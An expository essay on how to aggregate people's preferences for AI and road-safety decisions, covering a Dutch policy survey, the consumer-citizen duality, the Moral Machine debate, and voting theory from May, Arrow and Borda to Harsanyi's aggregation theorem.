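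To test the models, the researchers used 75 principles from an earlier exercise in which about 1,000 broadly representative US adults proposed and voted on rules for AI. Another model, GPT-5.2, wrote 3,000 questions based on the principles and ranked the answers. Among the largest models tested, which had 8 billion parameters, the hard-panel model beat the unweighted model trained on all raters in 61.8% of comparisons, and the soft-panel model beat the unweighted model in 52.0%. The hard-panel model also won 57.6% of comparisons with a model trained on 230 raters whom PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the United States.

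The hard panel's larger lead is difficult to attribute to representativeness, because the soft panel has the same objective on average. The lead may come partly from the particular panel drawn, or from repeated training on a tenth as much data. Sana and colleagues retrained the hard-panel model for fewer steps and ruled out the possibility that it led only because it had changed more during training. The soft panel is a cleaner test of representativeness, but unlike the unweighted baseline, it gives prolific raters no extra weight, so even its two-point advantage may not come from demographic balance.

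Meeting quotas also doesn't guarantee that a panel represents the population. The 145-member panel resembled American adults on the chosen characteristics, but only 56 of its members took part from the United States. Weighting can't account for people who are missing from the pool altogether. Researchers could reweight the 99 Dutch commuters by age and gender, but they would still have no answers from people who never drive.

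### The same people as drivers and as citizens

Once a person has standing, a designer must still decide which of her preferences to use. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would drive fast too, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy. A designer could argue that either car follows her values.

Transport economists have usually asked people to choose as travellers. Respondents compare routes that differ in time, cost and safety, and the economists use these choices to calculate what respondents would pay for each improvement. *Economic valuation of preventing fatal and serious road injuries*, a study in four European countries, used this method to value a statistical life at €6.2 million and an hour of travel time at €16.10. The value of a statistical life is the total that many people would pay for small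 reductions in risk that together prevent one death. On the study's figures, preventing one death is worth as much as saving about 385,000 hours of travel. Governments can use such values in cost–benefit analyses of new roads.

Critics object that what people want for themselves as drivers may differ from what they want their government to do. *Scrutinizing Consumer-Citizen Duality Towards Safety and Travel Time Trade-Offs* (Nisa, 2018) describes five experiments in which Mouter and colleagues tested this with Dutch car users.

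| Role | What respondents chose between |
|---|---|
| Driver | Two routes that differed in travel time, deaths per year and toll |
| Driver | Two routes without a toll |
| Driver, told that the answers would inform government investment | Two routes or the present situation |
| Citizen | Two routes, one of which to recommend to the government |
| Citizen | Two policies that differed in time saved for 80,000 travellers and in fatal accidents prevented |

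Respondents put more weight on safety relative to travel time when they answered as citizens. Mouter and colleagues point out that a cost–benefit analysis based on the citizen answers would therefore rate projects that improve safety more highly than current analyses do.

Nisa found a similar difference among users of motorbike taxis in Jakarta. They would accept 12.48 extra minutes of travel to avoid one traffic casualty when choosing as passengers between rides without a stated fare, and 16.71 minutes, about a third more, when choosing as citizens between speed-limit policies. The passenger figure fell to 5.86 minutes when the choice of rides included a fare. The citizen figure is uncertain, because the estimated weight on travel time became statistically significant only after Nisa dropped the constant from the model.

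To find out why the answers differ, Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee (2018), in *The consumer-citizen duality*, asked people to choose both as consumers and as citizens, and then to explain their choices. Some respondents thought that the government has a duty of care for the safety of the road network, while drivers are largely responsible for their own travel times. Others said that the government should build safer roads because drivers tend to pick the fastest route. A person who reasons this way can take the fast road and vote to make it safer without contradiction, so neither answer has to be a mistake or a pretence.

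According to *Value of Time a citizen perspective*, people would pay more for a saving in travel time out of taxes already collected than out of their own income.

In the survey behind the three Dutch classes, people supported or opposed a national programme, which is closer to a citizen's choice than a driver's. The safety-focused majority may therefore be partly a product of the question. This matters more in Contest B, where the majority class would switch from policy 7 to policy 11 if its weight on injuries fell by about a third while its weights on tax and time stayed the same. In Contest A, its weights on both injuries and deaths would have to fall by about 61% before it preferred policy 3. Nisa's passengers gave safety 25% less weight relative to time than they did as citizens, or 65% less when the ride had a fare. Motorbike taxis in Jakarta are a loose guide to Dutch cars, but differences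 of this size suggest that the majority's preference in Contest B might not hold if its members chose as drivers. Testing this would require asking the same commuters to choose as drivers.

### When a belief looks like a value

Mouter and colleagues also collected reasons based on beliefs about risk. Some drivers thought their own risk was below average or that they could control it. Others thought the risk to any one driver was trivial, or that they could not tell a safer route from a more dangerous one in real life.

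Drivers cannot all be safer than average, but those who believe the risk on a single journey is small are right. The European Commission's *Speeding societal vs individual consequences* explains that drivers hardly ever experience the harm that speeding does, though they notice its advantages on every trip. The harm becomes visible only in national totals, which is how the Dutch survey presented it.

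A choice model cannot separate such beliefs from values, because people's choices reflect only the combined effect of the two. A respondent might share the safety-focused class's valuation of about €600 for 100 fewer serious injuries, but suspect that a policy said to prevent 100 will prevent only 37. She would then give up about €220 for it, the same as the time-focused class, and the model would underestimate how much she values preventing injuries. Such scepticism would not explain why the time-focused class also puts so much weight on travel time, so the classes probably differ in more than their beliefs.

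Beliefs about the danger of speeding vary enough to make this a real problem. In a survey of 2,500 American motorists reported in Streetsblog USA's *Why So Many U.S. Drivers Think Speeding Is Perfectly Safe* (2023), only 46.5% thought driving more than 15 miles per hour over the limit on a freeway was very or extremely dangerous. Yet speeding persists even though most American drivers acknowledge that excessive speed makes crashes more likely and more severe, as Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues note in *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026).

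Baum and Slavkovik's model of machine decision-making separates uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about what matters morally. A survey could similarly separate beliefs from values by asking respondents how many injuries they expect each policy to prevent. The machine could then combine people's values with the best available accident forecast instead of each person's own guess. This would change some people's apparent preferences, but only by replacing a belief that evidence can test.

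### Should some preferences be left out?

Some philosophers would go further and discard certain preferences even when they are sincere and well informed. The economist John Harsanyi defended adding up everyone's utility but excluded preferences that stem from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others and so cannot oblige anyone to help one person hurt another. This view would exclude a motorist's enjoyment of frightening cyclists but still count his other preferences, such as his wish to get home quickly.

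Ronald Dworkin drew a different line, between *personal* preferences, about one's own enjoyment, and *external* preferences, about what other people should get. In one of his examples, people who do not swim want their town to build a pool instead of a theatre because they admire swimmers. If the town counts that preference, each swimmer benefits from her own preference and somebody else's, so swimmers count more than once. Prejudice has the reverse effect, because people whom others despise count for less.

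Robert Goodin used the term "laundering preferences" for filtering people's preferences before they are counted. A constitution can filter the results of a vote by protecting rights, but Goodin defended filtering what goes into the vote as well. He also pointed out that people filter some of their own preferences. Someone who has to defend a policy in public will look for reasons that others could accept, and may set aside a purely selfish wish as a result.

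These approaches conflict on how to treat the Dutch answers. A commuter without children might support policy 7 because she wants other people's children to be safe. Harsanyi's filter would admit her preference because it isn't malicious, and Goodin's argument favours public-spirited answers like hers. Dworkin's test would exclude it as an external preference. Whether including it amounts to double counting depends on who has standing. If children already have a say through a proxy, her preference counts them again. Children have no say in the Dutch survey, so preferences like hers are among the few ways their safety can affect the result.

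The main objection to filtering is that it reintroduces the designer's values. Somebody has to decide which motives are malicious, and people's choices rarely show their motives. A man who opposes a cycle lane may resent cyclists, or he may need somewhere to park his van. Baum adds that ideas about who is antisocial or mentally unfit have changed greatly over time, so a filter that seems obvious today may reflect a prejudice.

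Designers could try to avoid judging motives by asking what each person would want after careful reflection, as Harsanyi also proposed. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's values. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully to the conclusion that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Designers would also have to decide whether people should reflect alone or in groups, and for how long. Groups may encourage kindness, but they can also encourage conformity and favouritism towards their own members.

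This objection is strong against filters that depend on guessing people's motives, but weaker against correcting a belief about accident rates. It also applies to designers who refuse to filter, because asking people to answer as drivers or as citizens already favours one set of preferences over another. Designers can at least calculate the result with and without a proposed filter. If the winner changes, the outcome depends on the decision to filter as well as on the public's preferences.

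### Can a survey tell a car how to act?

The philosopher John Harris objects to using surveys of moral preferences for this purpose. He criticizes the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which 2.3 million people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) set out his case and reply to it in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. Harris argues that majorities can be wrong, and compares the experiment to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would like. He considers the answers ill-informed and hasty, whereas a society's public morality develops slowly through its history, culture and experience. He also thinks the experimenters ignored the law, which does not let drivers choose innocent people to kill.

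Paulo and colleagues accept that a majority can be wrong, but reply that individuals can be too, including moral philosophers, whose judgements also shift with the order and wording of cases. They add that the law can change, and that in a democracy public preferences may properly influence those changes, within the limits of constitutional rights. They also quote one of the experimenters, Jean-François Bonnefon, who says that he wanted citizens to have a voice, especially where experts disagree, and that the aim was never to decide by polling what cars ought to do. These replies defend surveys as one input to a decision, but they do not justify programming a car to follow the most popular answer, and Harris's objection remains sound against anyone who would do that.

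The Moral Machine may not have measured its participants' preferences accurately, because it offered only two options, each of which killed somebody. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray repeated some of its questions with 2,352 people and found that 96.1% would save children over elderly people. When they added the option of treating both groups equally, 77.3% chose it. That option did not mention killing, so some people may have thought that nobody would die. With better wording and a new sample of 843 people, 61.1% still chose equal treatment, although 81.6% preferred to save the larger number of lives.

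The Moral Machine's creators replied that they had let 585,531 participants use sliders to adjust the priorities their answers implied. Almost all adjusted something, but the preference for saving the young remained strong. Paulo and colleagues suspect that some participants were reluctant to contradict the choices they had just made. They add that "equality" could mean ignoring people's characteristics or choosing at random, and nobody knows which the respondents had in mind. The Dutch survey also lacked a third option, such as asking for a different way of sharing the costs.

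Paulo and colleagues would let majority opinion decide questions of public morality, except when the majority decides against an identifiable minority. In their example, a population that is 70% elderly votes on whether cars should save the elderly or the young. A poll of car commuters on how much danger cyclists should face is similar, and the cyclists would not even have a vote.

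## Majority votes and ranking rules

The simplest way to settle a contest between two policies is to count how many people prefer each. In Martinho and colleagues' unrounded estimates, 64.6% of people are in the safety-focused class. If everyone votes with their class, policy 7 wins both Contest A and Contest B by 64.6% to 35.4%.

### The case for majority rule

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for choices between two options, majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie) and meets three conditions:

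- *Anonymity*: if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- *Neutrality*: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if an option is tied or ahead and one more voter moves to its side, it wins.

The proof starts with anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. Neutrality means that equal numbers must produce a tie, because switching everyone's vote would leave the count unchanged. Positive responsiveness means that one extra vote breaks the tie, and that further votes for the leader cannot undo its win. Of the 6,561 possible rules for three people voting on two road plans, only majority rule meets all three conditions.

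Anyone who wants a different rule for two options must therefore reject one of these conditions, and sometimes there is a reason to. A government that keeps the present road unless two-thirds of voters want a change violates neutrality, because it favours the present road whoever supports it. Weighting votes by how much each voter has at stake violates anonymity.

Bloc voting is a simplification that matters in Contest B. If individuals instead chose between policies 7 and 11 with the randomness that the logit formula assumes, about 78% of the safety-focused class would vote for policy 7, and nearly everyone else would vote for policy 11. Policy 7 would win by only about 51% to 49%. In Contest A, where the safety-focused class has a much stronger preference, the same calculation leaves the result at 65% to 35%.

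### Three options and the voting cycle

With three options, majority voting can fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose Anna, Bram and Carla rank three road plans as follows.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Junctions | Motorway | Tax cut |
| Bram | Motorway | Tax cut | Junctions |
| Carla | Tax cut | Junctions | Motorway |

Anna and Carla prefer the junctions to the motorway, Anna and Bram prefer the motorway to the tax cut, and Bram and Carla prefer the tax cut to the junctions. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, in which each plan loses to another by two votes to one.

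A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of voting. If the group first votes between the junctions and the motorway, the junctions win and then lose to the tax cut. If it starts with the motorway and the tax cut, the motorway wins and then loses to the junctions. A chair who knows everyone's ranking can get any of the three plans adopted by holding it back until the second vote.

### Arrow's theorem

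Arrow's theorem shows that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Arrow's requirements for an aggregation rule in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a consistent ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
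- *Weak Pareto*: the Pareto condition holds, so the group follows any unanimous preference.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting meets the last three but can produce a cycle, so it does not guarantee an ordering for every combination of rankings.

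The usual proof shows that any rule meeting the other four conditions has a dictator. It uses the idea of a *decisive* group, whose members always get their way when they agree, even if everyone else disagrees. The Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive.

The first step is to show that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose a group can get the junctions ranked above the motorway against everyone else's wishes. Suppose also that its members rank the junctions first, the motorway second and the tax cut third, while everyone else puts the motorway first and ranks the other two however they like. The collective ranking must put the junctions above the motorway, because the group has that power, and the motorway above the tax cut, because everyone agrees on it. To be consistent, it must also put the junctions above the tax cut. Only the group's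 members had a fixed ranking of that pair, so by independence they get their way on it whatever the others think. The same argument with other options covers every pair.

The second step is to show that a decisive group of two or more people always contains a smaller decisive group. If Anna and Bram are decisive together and the three voters have the rankings in the table, the collective ranking puts the motorway above the tax cut, because Anna and Bram both do. If it also puts the junctions above the tax cut, Anna has prevailed alone, because Bram and Carla both prefer the tax cut. If it doesn't, then the motorway, which is above the tax cut, must also be above the junctions, and Bram has prevailed alone, because Anna and Carla both prefer the junctions. Either way, one person has prevailed against everyone else on one pair, and by the first step that person prevails on every pair. Repeating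 this reasoning reduces any larger decisive group to one person.

One way out is to give up unrestricted domain, because some combinations of rankings may never occur. Suppose voters must choose a speed limit of 80, 100 or 120 km/h, and each likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting never cycles, and the median voter's favourite wins. This works because the limits lie along a single line. The Dutch policies differ in four effects, so there is no obvious way to arrange them along a line.

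### When one class has more than half the votes

The Dutch classes avoid cycles for a simpler reason. One class contains more than half the voters, so its ranking wins every pairwise vote and becomes the collective ranking. There would be no cycle even if the three classes were equal in size, because no three of the 16 policies produce the pattern in Anna, Bram and Carla's table.

The difficulty in the Dutch case is that one class wins every vote. The 16 policies form 120 pairs, and the utilities that Martinho and colleagues published show how each class would vote on each pair. All three classes agree on 74 pairs, most obviously when one policy is better in every respect. They disagree on the other 46, and the safety-focused class, which is the majority, wins all of these. The tax-focused class loses 28 and the time-focused class loses 33. Both lose in 15 of the contests, including Contests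 A and B. The exact counts are uncertain because several of the smaller classes' weights are imprecise, but the majority class would win every vote whatever those weights were.

Many rules that are more elaborate pick the same winner. When the options are policies 3, 7 and 11, policy 7 has more than half of the first-place votes, so it wins an instant runoff without any transfers. Ranked pairs also elects policy 7, with no cycle to break. Any rule that elects an option whenever it beats every other in pairwise votes will give the safety-focused class its first choice from every list of policies.

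Arrow's conditions allow this. The safety-focused class is not a dictator in his sense, since the rule would have followed other people if they had been the majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar point by Aanund Hylland, that one person in a perfectly democratic process may simply be on the winning side of every issue. But Arrow's conditions do not limit how often the same people may lose, and a persistent minority may have a complaint that his theorem does not address.

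### How a third policy changes a Borda count

The Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. It is one of the few well-known ranking rules under which an option can lose even when a majority of voters rank it first. With only policies 7 and 11 on the ballot, it gives the same result as a majority vote, and policy 7 wins.

We can now add policy 3, which is the same as policy 11 except that it leads to more deaths instead of fewer. Every class ranks it below policy 11, so it cannot win.

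| Class | Share | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-focused | 13.9% | Policy 11 | Policy 3 | Policy 7 |
| Safety-focused | 64.6% | Policy 7 | Policy 11 | Policy 3 |
| Time-focused | 21.5% | Policy 11 | Policy 3 | Policy 7 |

Policy 7 averages 2 × 0.646 = 1.29 points per voter. Policy 11 averages (2 × 0.354) + (1 × 0.646) = 1.35 points, so it wins. The collective ranking of the two policies has reversed, even though no voter has changed their mind about them.

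The reversal comes from where people place policy 3. The minorities put it between the other two, so each of their ballots gives policy 11 a two-point lead over policy 7. The majority puts it last, so each of its ballots gives policy 7 only a one-point lead. The minorities cast just 35.4% of the ballots, but their two-point leads add up to more than the majority's one-point leads.

This shows the appeal of Borda as a compromise rule. Policy 11 is nobody's last choice, while policy 7 is the last choice of more than a third of voters. The minorities would even accept policy 3, with more injuries and deaths, to avoid the higher taxes and longer journeys of policy 7. A majority vote between policies 7 and 11 ignores that information. If the units are comparable, the estimated utilities suggest that the information is useful, because the minorities' preferences in Contest B are more than three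 times as strong as the majority's.

However, the compromise depends heavily on which other options are on the ballot. The present situation is a more natural third option than policy 3, and including it gives a different result.

| Options on the ballot | Points per voter for policy 7 | Points per voter for policy 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 11 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 7, 11 and 3 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| 7, 11 and the present situation | 1.29 | 0.71 |
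| 7, 11, 3 and the present situation | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| All 16 policies | 9.4 | 10.4 |

Listing the present situation as an option helps policy 7 because the safety-focused class prefers the present situation to policy 11. An official who wanted policy 11 could therefore add policy 3 to the list and leave the present situation off. The list of options also matters in AI training, because fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons can amount to a Borda count.

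Policy 11's win over policy 7 in the three-policy count is also fragile. It requires the majority class to be smaller than two-thirds of voters, and the estimated share is only two percentage points below that. With 99 respondents, the standard error would be nearly five points even if we knew which class each respondent belonged to.

The majority could also recover its victory by misreporting its preferences. If about one in ten members of the safety-focused class falsely ranked policy 11 below policy 3, policy 7 would win. The minorities could not counter this by misreporting their own preferences, because they already rank policy 11 first and policy 7 last. When critics raised this problem, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people. Earlier advocates of the same method, Ramon Llull and Nicholas of Cusa, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth.

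### Is independence worth keeping?

The misreporting example violates Arrow's independence condition exactly, because the collective order of policies 7 and 11 changes even though the options and every voter's order of those two policies stay the same. Adding policy 3 to the ballot is a slightly different case, because Arrow's condition applies to different rankings of a fixed list of options. Both reversals happen because Borda lets preferences about a third option affect the comparison of two others.

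Independence protects a vote from *spoilers*, candidates who cannot win but who change the winner by drawing support away from a similar rival. The economist Eric Maskin accepts that this protection is desirable but thinks independence is stronger than it needs to be. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), he objects that it prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people feel. He proposes a weaker condition, under which the result between two options may also depend on how many other options each voter places between them. In the Dutch example, that number determines whether one option leads another by one point or two.

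Maskin proved that this weaker condition, combined with several others that nearly all voting rules in use satisfy, leaves only the Borda count. His proof assumed a continuous mass of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extended the result to finite groups in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* by adding the requirement that small changes in preferences should not affect the outcome too much. The other conditions matter because different rules also satisfy Maskin's version of independence, and Gendler (2024) studies such rules in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*.

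Another way of weakening independence again favors policy 7 over policy 11. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) combine their own weaker version of independence with five widely satisfied conditions and arrive at Split Cycle, a method that discards the narrowest victory in each cycle and keeps the rest. The Dutch preferences contain no cycles, so policy 7 defeats policy 11 whatever else is on the list. A designer who agrees that Arrow's condition is too strict still has to choose a replacement, and in Contest B that choice can determine the winner.

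The number of options ranked between two others is a crude measure of strength of preference, because it depends on who wrote the list. Three nearly identical bypass proposals would count as three steps, while a large difference in deaths might count as one. Where we can measure strength of preference directly, adding it up seems better than inferring it from the number of options in between. The Borda count is more useful when we have only rankings and the list of options is hard to manipulate.

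There is little evidence so far on how the Borda rule performs with real moral judgements. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023) reports a trial with data from 51,122 people who had answered all 13 of their Moral Machine dilemmas. The researchers defined six ethical principles, such as saving the most human lives or sparing pedestrians who were crossing legally, and gave each a share of 100 delegates in an imaginary parliament according to how closely people's choices had followed it. Borda seemed to work well on average, but the results varied widely between dilemmas and depended on how the researchers had worded the principles. The researchers recommend caution. Each dilemma had only two options, so Borda could differ from a majority vote only when delegates whose principle gave no clear answer awarded no points. One argument for using Borda in such a parliament is that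 it avoids options that many members find unacceptable, but this trial could not test whether it finds good compromises, because that requires at least three options.

### When rankings express moral views

Arrow's framework treats all rankings alike, whether they reflect a wish for a shorter commute or a belief about what is right. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, examines what changes when the inputs are moral rankings. His question comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what makes them true. On one theory, an option is morally better if ideal advisors, who are rational, well informed and impartial, would prefer it. If the advisors disagree, the theory needs an aggregation rule to determine what is morally better.

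The most important difference concerns strength of preference. We can sensibly say that curing a man's chronic headaches would improve his life more than a bigger television would. Adler thinks it would be weird to say that the man should give to one charity instead of another because doing so would make a bigger difference to his "moral satisfaction". He also sees no sense in saying that a believer in animal rights would be morally better off than a sceptic if the government regulated factory farms. If he is right, moral rankings can't be added up on a common scale, although personal interests may have one. His case is more convincing for comparisons between people than for comparisons within one person's views, since people often say that one wrong is much worse than another.

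Adler departs from Arrow most clearly over completeness, the part of the social ordering condition that requires every pair of options to be ranked. He allows both the advisors and the final ranking to leave some pairs unranked, meaning that neither option is better and the two are not equally good. This removes the contradiction in Arrow's theorem, but Adler proves that only one rule then satisfies independence, anonymity and two versions of the Pareto condition if there are at least three options and the advisors could have any rankings. Under this *Unanimity Rule*, one option is at least as good as another only if every advisor thinks it is.

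The Unanimity Rule, applied to the three Dutch classes, would rank the 74 pairs of policies on which they agree and leave the other 46 unranked. It would put policy 11 above policy 3 but would not rank policy 7 against either. The Dutch respondents are not ideal advisors, and some may have been thinking of their own commutes, so this is only an analogy. It still shows that the rule gives no answer when groups disagree, which is when people need one.

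Adler also considers whether unrestricted domain is realistic. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that fully rational people would all want the same things, which would leave nothing to aggregate. Adler thinks this is reasonable to believe but doesn't follow from the idea of rationality. Disagreement could also be limited. No ideal advisor is likely to prefer a policy that tortures more babies, but advisors might well rank a loss of liberty and a physical injury differently. If their possible rankings are similar enough to rule out cycles, majority voting becomes available again. Adler points out, however, that the Unanimity Rule returns if some other choices allow every possible disagreement and the same pattern of rankings must give the same result whatever the options are.

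Adler is more reluctant to give up independence. He argues that how we rank a policy that makes people happier against one that gives them more freedom should not depend on whether the government is also considering a health policy. This is persuasive if the question is which of two policies is morally better. The Borda result is then hard to defend, because policy 3 has no bearing on the merits of policies 7 and 11. But Adler acknowledges that if independence helps to produce a rule that leaves most contested questions unanswered, that may be an indirect reason to reject it despite its appeal.

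Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, accept that argument in a related setting. They discuss theories that compare people's well-being by combining everyone's preferences about whose life it would be better to live, and in which circumstances. They too drop completeness, and they also relax unrestricted domain and consistency. They still find that any rule satisfying independence, anonymity and the Pareto condition gives every person a veto, a result they call the Spinelessness Theorem. For example, one person who thought education was harmful could prevent the conclusion that a life with more of it is better. Greaves and Lederman know of no good argument for independence in their setting, so they recommend looking for rules that violate it.

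Leaving some options unranked is even less useful to a government than to a philosopher. Greaves and Lederman observe that policy makers need a plan for every contingency, which gives them a reason to insist on a complete ranking.

Giving up independence does not necessarily help the minorities, though. Greaves and Lederman consider the Kemeny–Young method the most promising starting point. For each possible collective ranking, it counts how many times voters disagree with that ranking about a pair of options, and it selects the ranking with the fewest disagreements. With the Dutch classes, that is the safety-focused class's own ranking, so policy 7 stays above policy 11 on every list that includes both.

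## Adding up preferences on a common scale

A majority vote ignores how strongly people feel, and a Borda count only guesses at it from the other options on the ballot. The *weighted sum* that Martinho and colleagues used in their three-class system takes strength of preference into account directly:

W(policy) = sum over all classes of (class share × the class's utility for the policy)

The policy with the highest total wins. In a contest between two policies, only the gap between each class's utilities matters.

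| Class | Share | Contest A | Share × gap | Contest B | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-focused | 13.9% | Policy 3 by 3.82 | 0.53 | Policy 11 by 4.94 | 0.68 |
| Safety-focused | 64.6% | Policy 7 by 4.07 | 2.63 | Policy 7 by 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Time-focused | 21.5% | Policy 3 by 3.27 | 0.70 | Policy 11 by 3.99 | 0.86 |

In Contest A, the majority's choice, policy 7, also has the higher weighted sum, 2.63 to 1.23. In Contest B, nearly two-thirds of people prefer policy 7, but policy 11 has the higher weighted sum, 1.54 to 0.81, because the minorities' preferences are much stronger.

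This result is more robust than the Borda count's. Policy 11 wins whether or not policy 3 is on the list, and it would keep winning until the safety-focused class made up about 78% of the population, assuming the minorities kept their relative sizes. However, the result depends on treating one unit of utility as equally important in every class.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians added up utilities long before anyone gave a good reason for adding them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took this step for granted. Harsanyi supplied an argument in 1955. It concerns lotteries, meaning prospects whose outcome depends on chance, and has three premises:

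- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The collective's preferences between lotteries satisfy them too.
- *Ex ante Pareto*: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good collectively. If it is also better for someone, it is better collectively.

The axioms require, among other things, a complete and consistent ranking of lotteries. Anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Economists call these utilities *von Neumann–Morgenstern* (VNM) utilities. To measure Anna's, we can assign 0 to her worst outcome and 1 to her best. If she is indifferent between a wider motorway and a lottery with a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst, the motorway has a utility of 0.7 for her.

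Harsanyi's *aggregation theorem* shows that, if the three premises hold, the collective must rank options by a weighted sum of people's VNM utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof needs only two people. Let W(a, b) be the collective utility of an outcome that gives Anna a utility of a and Bram a utility of b, and set W(0, 0) to 0. The council can toss a coin in two ways:

- Heads gives Anna a and Bram b, and tails gives both of them 0.
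- Heads gives Anna a and Bram 0, and tails gives Anna 0 and Bram b.

Under either toss, Anna has a 50% chance of a, and Bram has a 50% chance of b. Both are indifferent between the two tosses, so by ex ante Pareto the collective must be indifferent too:

½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

Since W(0, 0) is 0, this means that W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). Anna's part can then be separated into her utility and a weight. By the definition of her scale, she is indifferent between having a for certain and having a probability a of her best outcome. Bram gets 0 either way, so the collective is also indifferent, and W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bram, which gives

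W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1)

The constants W(1, 0) and W(0, 1) are Anna's and Bram's weights.

The first coin toss always treats Anna and Bram alike, while the second always leaves one of them behind. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto. But rejecting it can lead the council to choose worse prospects for both Anna and Bram. This would happen if the council preferred the first toss so much that it would choose it even with a biased coin that gave both of them only a 49% chance.

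A forum post about designing AI, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, uses the theorem to defend adding utilities. It warns that a machine using any other rule could make a choice that is bad for everyone in the population. In the coin example, however, the choice is worse for both people only before the toss. Afterwards, an egalitarian can point out that neither person ended up worse off than the other.

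In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to a different premise, that the collective should follow expected utility theory. Suppose the council can afford a project for either Anna or Bram, but not both, and helping one would be as good as helping the other. Expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than choosing Anna, though many people would think the coin toss fairer.

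The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* argues that the premises, though each looks harmless, are very demanding when combined. They jointly imply that an even chance of 0 or 1 for Anna must count the same as 0.5 for certain, whatever happens to Bram. This rules out giving less weight to Anna's gains as she becomes better off. The post shows how much of the conclusion is already in the premises, though it does not find an error in the proof.

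### What does the sum measure?

Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. VNM utilities describe how people choose between lotteries, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being, and the two might differ. Suppose each person's VNM utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives Anna a well-being of 100 and Bram 0, and another gives each of them 36. Adding up well-being favours the first policy, by 100 to 72, but adding up VNM utilities favours the second, by 12 to 10.

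The economist John Weymark developed the objection by arguing that even the adding is partly a matter of presentation. We could replace everyone's VNM utilities with their squares without changing anyone's preferences or the collective ranking, but we could no longer get that ranking by simply adding the new numbers.

Greaves thinks this dispute is mostly about the meaning of a word. She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" had no precise meaning for comparing how much better one outcome was than another. Harsanyi could therefore use VNM utility to make the term precise without contradicting an established measure. In the example, a critic would have to explain why 100 is the true measure of Anna's well-being when her choices between lotteries imply 10.

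Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply formally in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They imagine a utilitarian observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being and whose ranking of lotteries satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then applies to the observer, so the same ranking must follow both total well-being and a weighted sum of VNM utilities. They prove that, given some technical assumptions, this is possible only if the measures of well-being and VNM utility differ at most in their unit and zero point. The square-root example fails this test because the two sums rank the policies differently.

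This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a utilitarian should satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. But a critic who is sure that well-being and VNM utility differ could conclude that a utilitarian should reject one of the conditions. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepted that he and Sen had overlooked a relevant feature of expected utility theory that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified.

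The theorem gives the Dutch calculation less support than it seems to. The survey's utilities measure how reliably a class chooses one policy over another, rather than its attitudes to risk or its well-being. The survey did not ask about lotteries, so these are not VNM utilities.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Greaves agrees with critics that Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* form of utilitarianism, in which one person's well-being could count for more than another's. Since the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk can choose units that make all the weights equal to 1. But then how much each person counts depends on the choice of units.

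### Why the Dutch utilities have no common unit

The logit model has the same problem in a practical form. To estimate a class's weights, researchers must fix the amount of random error in its choices, and the standard model gives every class the same amount. In reality some classes may answer more erratically than others. Suppose we could express every class's utilities in one common unit, and let σ be the relative amount of noise in a class's choices. The model then recovers only a ratio:

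estimated weight = weight in the common unit / σ

If a class's weights and its noise both double, the probability of every choice stays the same. So we cannot tell from the answers whether a class cares a lot and answers erratically or cares less and answers consistently.

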